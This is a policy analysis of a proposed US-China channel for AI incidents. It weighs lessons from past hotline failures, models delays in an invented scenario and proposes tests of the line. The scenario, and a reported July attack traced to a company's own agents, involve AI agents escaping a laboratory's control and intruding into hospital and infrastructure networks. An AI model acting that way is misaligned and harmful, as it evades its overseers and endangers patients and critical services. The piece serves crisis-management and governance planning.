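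*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated channel for time-sensitive incidents. Its examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries, and non-state thieves who steal an advanced model's weights and spread them around the world. The theft example is useful because it calls for a warning before anything has happened in the receiving country. If the threshold were damage or access in the receiving country, the United States would have no reason to warn China until somebody used the stolen model against China.

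The governments also have to agree on what the threshold covers and who applies it. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted before the Shenzhen summit, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Huxiu argues that China's main concern is reciprocity, since a definition that Washington wrote and interpreted alone would let it demand explanations from Beijing whenever it liked. But if each government judges only its own incidents, it could decide that none of them qualifies. Outsiders could not easily check that judgment because, as Huxiu notes, satellite images can be used to count missiles but not to tell how serious an accident inside an AI company was.

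A threshold for notices can cover only incidents the sending government knows about. In July the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out whose agents were responsible. An AI channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, and the victim should be able to ask questions with little evidence. A government might reasonably promise to answer any question about an intrusion into critical infrastructure, even if the incident turns out to be below the threshold for a notice.

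### Whether domestic rules must come first

Triolo, the Lianhe Zaobao commentary and, most forcefully, Al-Sayed argue that an AI channel depends on domestic rules. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) work because each government reports on its own weapons, so the sender of a notice is responsible for the action and understands it. But private companies build the most advanced AI systems, so Al-Sayed considers the nuclear model pointless for AI unless governments also regulate those companies. She also worries that a link between governments could turn a company's safety failure into a diplomatic matter and hide who was responsible for it.

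The evidence of 2026 supports her main point. Washington could not have warned anyone about the Medicare portal while it knew nothing about it, however good its connection to the other capital. Governments probably know even less about incidents that a company's own agents cause abroad, because neither country has rules that clearly cover them.

But the two governments do not need complete rules before opening a channel. Beijing already receives victims' reports quickly under its cybersecurity measures, so Chinese officials would have something to ask about on the first day. Some companies have also reported incidents when the law did not require it, so Washington would have had at least some information to pass on in 2026. Al-Sayed herself thinks that agreeing on short, formatted messages could make both governments work out the technical and organisational questions that lead to wider rules.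 If a Chinese official asked which American company was running a certain agent and Washington could not find out for a week, Congress would have a clear example of the problem the stalled bills were meant to address.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that the two governments begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them, according to VOA. In that discussion, they could compare what each can require its companies to tell it. This would show each side which of its questions the other could not currently answer, without revealing secrets.

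Reporting rules also help only after something has gone wrong. Abiri (2026) makes this point about notification systems in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, though he calls the September agreement a good first step. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. For an incident channel, the most useful requirement would be that developers can identify their own agents from a description of the traffic and stop them on request. If a country's developers could do both within an hour, its duty officer would have something to tell the other government while an agent was still running.

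## Testing the features on past cases and an AI emergency

Suppose an American company notices within an hour that its AI agents have escaped and immediately tells Washington. Washington still has to reach someone in Beijing who will accept the message, understand it and reply. Political insulation, pre-delegated authority and working-level technical contact could each make that more likely, and the four well-known hotline failures give a rough idea of how much.

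### Four failures and three features

The table gives a judgement on whether each feature would have brought the American callers a useful reply at least several hours sooner. Nobody can rerun these crises, so each judgement has a confidence level.

| Case | Political insulation | Pre-delegated authority | Working-level technical contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: Belgrade embassy bombing | Perhaps. Jiang took a call about Taiwan nine weeks later, so he had not rejected the line itself. *Low confidence* | Probably not. Clinton wanted Jiang, and no subordinate could stand in for him. *Medium* | Probably not. Beijing later rejected a detailed explanation of the mistake. *Medium* |
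| 2001: EP-3 collision | Not on the first day, when nobody had announced a break in contact. Perhaps later, when Jiang stayed off the phone. *Medium* | Yes, for the first 12 hours. The foreign ministry made contact itself that evening, apparently once it had instructions. *Medium to high* | A little. Prueher's acquaintances helped later, but Beijing chose not to use the MMCA. *Low* |
| 2022: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Probably for the talks, which Beijing cut by announcement. Less clearly for the phone calls. *Medium for the talks, low for the calls* | No. The silence lasted for months. *High* | No. Beijing cancelled the specialists' own meetings. *High* |
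| 2023: balloon shootdown | Perhaps. A confidential request might have been easier to accept. *Low* | No. The defence ministry had made a decision and explained it. *High* | Probably not. The two countries' diplomats kept talking, and the ministry still refused. *Medium* |

Pre-delegated authority is the only feature we can be fairly confident would have helped, and only for half a day in 2001. Insulation might have helped in more of the failures, but the evidence is weaker because nobody knows whether Beijing would have kept a promise to go on talking. The case for technical contact is the weakest. In June 1999 Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, went to Beijing to explain how the targeting error had happened, and the Chinese government rejected his account. Specialists might have given the same explanation five weeks earlier, but their audience would probably have been just as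 sceptical.

These judgements depend on whether Beijing refused to answer or was unable to. The evidence is clearest for 2023, when both governments agreed that China had declined the call. The Independent reported that Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told senators that week that American generals were also trying to open more lines and that "the PLA is not answering that call". In 2022 Beijing openly chose to stop the talks, but there is too little evidence to show why its officers did not return the phone calls.

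In 2001 China seems to have been unable to respond at first and to have refused later. The sources disagree about how long the first silence lasted. Pacific Forum puts it at 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the American embassy, as calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". Prueher remembered about 12 hours, and the American Foreign Policy Council gives the same figure. Officials waiting for instructions could have caused a delay of either length.

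Sources also disagree about which line the Americans tried. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 2001, but Pacific Forum says the presidential hotline was not used. If Pacific Forum is right, the collision is poor evidence about how a leaders' line performs.

We can't tell whether Jiang was unwilling or unable to respond in the 1999 case, although War on the Rocks describes his silence as a refusal. In six days, China's leaders would have had time to argue about whether the bombing was deliberate and then to wait for public anger to cool. Only Chinese records could show how much of the delay came from each.

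The four cases may also make insulation look more necessary than it is. A China specialist interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) said that Beijing usually prefers private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation. The Chinese request to speak to Milley at the end of 2020 fits this pattern. Beijing seems to have been more angry than afraid in 2022 and 2023, and it might answer the phone if an AI incident frightened it. But in 1999 Chinese leaders seriously considered whether the United States had attacked them on purpose, and Jiang still waited.

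### An invented emergency

This example is invented, including the delays. A group of AI agents escapes during a test at a US laboratory and enters the network of a hospital in eastern China. It is 9 a.m. in Beijing and 8 p.m. the previous day in Washington. Two days earlier, China began military exercises around Taiwan and stopped returning American calls. By hour 2, the hospital's doctors can't open patient records. The hospital and the provincial authorities then take all the time that China's reporting rules allow most operators, so Beijing learns of the intrusion at hour 7.

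If the two governments have only a bare telephone line, events might unfold like this:

- **Hour 6:** The laboratory notices that its agents have escaped. This is generous, since OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents.
- **Hour 18:** The company tells the US government, after its engineers and lawyers have spent 12 hours checking.
- **Hour 30:** Officials in Washington finish a 12-hour argument about what to say, and call Beijing.
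- **Hour 90:** Beijing acknowledges the call. Of the 60-hour delay, 48 hours are political, because Chinese leaders don't want to be seen talking to Washington. Officials spend the other 12 getting permission to reply, about as long as the foreign ministry was silent in 2001.
- **Hour 126:** The two sides confirm whose agents are in the hospital and how to stop them. They have spent 12 hours getting permission to share facts and 24 matching their records.
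- **Hour 150:** The presidents speak, after their staffs have taken 24 hours to arrange it.

This timetable includes no waiting period for booking the first call. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* cites the 48 hours' notice required on the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), but that requirement applies only to routine calls. According to the crisis procedures reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, "a call may be requested without advance notice" during a crisis, although the two sides still have to agree on a time.

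Each feature would shorten a different part of the timetable. Insulation is assumed to remove the 48-hour political delay. Pre-delegated authority cuts three 12-hour waits for permission to one hour each: Washington's decision to notify, Beijing's acknowledgement and the clearance of technical facts. Technical contact cuts the time needed to match records from 24 hours to four, because the engineers have already agreed on formats and know whom to ask.

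| Delay in hours | Bare line | Insulation only | Authority only | Technical contact only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by the laboratory | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Company report | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Decision to notify | 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Acknowledgement | 60 | 12 | 49 | 60 | 1 |
| Exchange of technical facts | 36 | 36 | 25 | 16 | 5 |
| **Total until both sides have the facts** | **126** | **78** | **93** | **106** | **25** |
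| Leaders' call | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| **Total until the leaders speak** | **150** | **102** | **117** | **130** | **49** |

Insulation saves the most time in this example, but only because the assumed political delay is 48 hours. Pre-delegated authority saves 33 hours, so it would save more time than insulation if the political delay were shorter than that. In a month without political tension, insulation would save no time. If Beijing stayed silent for three and a half months, as its defence minister did in 2022, pre-delegated authority and technical contact would be useless without insulation, because the hospital's emergency would be over long before anyone replied.

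The features also matter more together if the receiving government has a deadline. Suppose China's leaders plan to decide at hour 36 whether to treat the intrusion as an attack and retaliate. With only one feature, the facts would arrive at least 42 hours too late. They would arrive at hour 45 with insulation and authority, hour 58 with insulation and technical contact, and hour 73 with authority and technical contact. They would arrive in time only with all three. If the leaders waited until hour 48, insulation and authority would be enough.

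Even with all three features, 18 of the 25 hours pass before the US government knows anything. If the laboratory took nine days to notice the escape, the facts would reach Beijing at hour 235 with all three features and at hour 336 with none. The features would still save 101 hours, but by hour 235 the intruders would have been in a Chinese hospital for nearly ten days.

Beijing could shorten this by asking Washington about the intrusion first, since in the original timetable it knows about the intrusion 11 hours before Washington does. Under a channel with all three features, a Chinese duty officer could send a description of the traffic at hour 7. An American officer could acknowledge it at hour 8 and ask the large laboratories to search their records. The company already knows that its agents are missing, so it might answer by hour 12, and the engineers could finish comparing records at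 hour 17 instead of hour 25. This would work only if Beijing asked before publicly accusing Washington of an attack, which would take some restraint during a dispute over Taiwan.

### With the roles reversed

Now suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory enter an American hospital during the same dispute. China has to send the warning, so the political delay comes before the call instead of after it. Officials in Beijing might spend 48 hours deciding whether to admit a Chinese failure at such a moment, and another 24 getting several levels of government to approve the message. Washington could probably acknowledge it within an hour, because the State Department already has a watch centre. If the other delays stay the same, both sides have the facts at hour 127, almost the same time as before.

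Washington can't see most of this delay, whereas a caller who gets no answer at least knows that something is wrong. American officials have no reason to expect a warning that Beijing hasn't sent.

Insulation would also help less, because a promise to keep the channel open would oblige China to answer but not to volunteer bad news. If the 48-hour political delay remained, both sides would get the facts at hour 73 rather than hour 25, even with the other two features. The two governments would need a separate promise to send notices, with a threshold clear enough that officials could not easily convince themselves that no notice was required.

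Chinese rules might help Beijing find the agents' owner. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary, Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration has recently required companies to make models traceable and to guard against loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies that rent out computing power could continuously monitor their machines for agents copying themselves without permission.

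Approving the message could be harder, because any of several agencies might want to change a warning before it went out. Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and other bodies share oversight of AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the four named bodies took part in the earlier AI talks with Washington as supporting agencies.

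American officials would also be quicker to suspect an attack. US agencies have said since 2024 that Chinese state hackers were positioning themselves inside American infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a conflict. An accidental intrusion into a hospital during a Taiwan crisis would look much like the start of that campaign. Beijing would therefore need better evidence for its warning than Washington would, and would have less time to supply it.

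### What the features can and cannot do

A channel that has to work within hours needs pre-delegated authority. Without it, both governments lose time even when they want to talk, because somebody has to approve each step. The only historical evidence for this is a half-day delay in 2001, so the judgement rests partly on how governments clear messages. The authority can be limited to acknowledging messages and sending agreed facts, which would remove most of the avoidable delay without letting an officer speak for the president.

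Insulation is just as necessary in a dispute, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous, but governments can't guarantee that they will keep a promise to provide it. If Beijing kept its promise in half of all such crises, a channel with all three features would deliver the facts at hour 25 in half of them and at hour 73 in the rest. Planners in both capitals would have to prepare for the slower result.

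Technical contact helps mainly in combination with the other two features. Engineers can't officially compare records until someone has answered the call and authorised them to share data. But without engineers, an authorised officer could promptly send facts that the other side can't use. Technical contact has the weakest historical support of the three features, partly because none of the four crises was mainly about a technical problem.

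Recent proposals cover the features unevenly. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes sending notices to technical staff without first passing them up the political chain, which combines authority with technical contact. It would also keep attribution off the channel, so duty officers would have fewer sensitive questions to clear. Because the arrangement would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, it would be easier to agree on but also easier to abandon. Its insulation would therefore come mostly from civilian hosts and regular use.

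In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) proposes an agreed crisis manual, designated crisis managers and a joint working group for US–China crises in general. The manual could record in advance what each manager may say, and the working group would give the people involved a reason to meet. Neither would do much to stop a leader from telling them to keep quiet.

None of the three features would supply the facts. Someone has to find the agents, and the company has to report them. Lee and Hedlin point out that the US government's main centre for testing AI has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British equivalent, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds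 and follow up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The features also can't make a government tell the truth about an attack it ordered, or make the other government believe a true denial.

### Tests before a crisis

Both governments could learn a good deal about an AI channel before they needed it, though not from meetings alone. The two militaries held several rounds of talks in 2024 and 2025 without producing a reliable crisis link, according to The Watch.

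The best precedent for testing is the Washington–Moscow line. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets every odd hour. Electrospaces (2012), a website about government communications, describes six two-person teams who staffed the Pentagon's end in eight-hour shifts. When a real message arrived, they locked the doors and came directly under the president's command. The hourly tests therefore confirmed that the equipment worked and that someone was awake, but not how quickly a president would answer.

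Test calls can also work between hostile governments. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian defence officials answered an American test call on a new line meant to prevent accidental clashes, according to The Independent's *Hello?*. The known first calls on China's hotlines, including the one from Gates in 2008, have been more ceremonial. USIP's *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict* describes how the Chinese and Japanese defence ministers opened their hotline with a scheduled call in May 2023.

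Unannounced calls would be more informative than announced ones, especially at night, on public holidays and during political disputes. The caller should begin with a code word that identifies the call as a test, so that nobody thinks a real attack is under way, and then ask a question that requires more than an acknowledgment. A prompt "message received" would not show whether the duty officer could say anything more.

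More tests during disputes would give Washington a better estimate of how reliable the line is in them. If Beijing answered 52 weekly tests in a row within the hour, Washington could be fairly confident that the line failed less than about 6 per cent of the time. (A line with a failure rate of 5.6 per cent has only a one-in-20 chance of passing 52 independent tests.) But if only three of those tests had fallen during a dispute, Washington could be equally confident only that the failure rate in disputes was below 63 per cent. Daily tests would provide 14 results in a two-week dispute and, if all succeeded, lower that limit to 19 per cent, though the officers might still behave differently when the message was real.

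Joint exercises would test the parts of a reply that a phone call can't. The two sides could work through the hospital example twice a year, using invented records, and time each step. A modest precedent is the cybercrime case that American and Chinese officials rehearsed together in 2016. The exercises would also show whom each side chooses to send. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. With the same mismatch in an exercise, the American engineers would have nobody to compare records with.

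Publishing response times would make it harder for either government to neglect the channel, though this has no obvious precedent between rival governments. Yearly figures would be safer than a public record of every missed call, which could turn each one into a diplomatic incident. The figures should include the time to the first useful fact as well as the time to an acknowledgement, since staff could otherwise achieve good times by quickly sending empty replies.

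Practice notices about minor incidents would be the most realistic test. Each government could send one a month, starting with incidents that companies have already made public, and the receiver could check it against its own records. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes consultation and review after incidents, where the two sides could discuss what a notice had left out. The closest model for this kind of practice may be the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both countries have joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly tests whether its members' contact points respond, and runs larger exercises around simulated accidents.

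The results could help to separate the competing explanations of the earlier failures:

| View | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing chooses silence | Replies are prompt in calm months and stop after arms sales or sanctions | Replies are equally slow in calm months and in disputes |
| Nobody on the line has authority | Acknowledgements are quick, but facts arrive only after senior officials have approved them | Duty officers send facts at night without asking anyone |
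| Specialists keep talking | Engineers continue tests and exercises while other talks are suspended | Governments cancel the exercises along with everything else |
| A channel changes little | Notices arrive after the press reports, or the receiver never acts on them | Notices lead the receiver to intrusions it had missed, or to a decision to wait |

Some results would be ambiguous. If Beijing refused to take part in unannounced tests, it might be planning to stay silent in a crisis, or its officials might fear embarrassment. US officials could fear embarrassment too, since a test at 3 a.m. in Washington might show that nobody there could reach the AI companies.

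The leaders have left room to agree on such tests. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September, a commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, observed that China had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue.

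The two militaries could start sooner with the line they already have. Because the DTL's procedures allow crisis calls without notice, the Pentagon could propose a few months of unannounced practice calls, answered by duty officers instead of ministers. If the calls were repeatedly answered, negotiators would have their first good evidence that a Chinese office will answer an unexpected American call.
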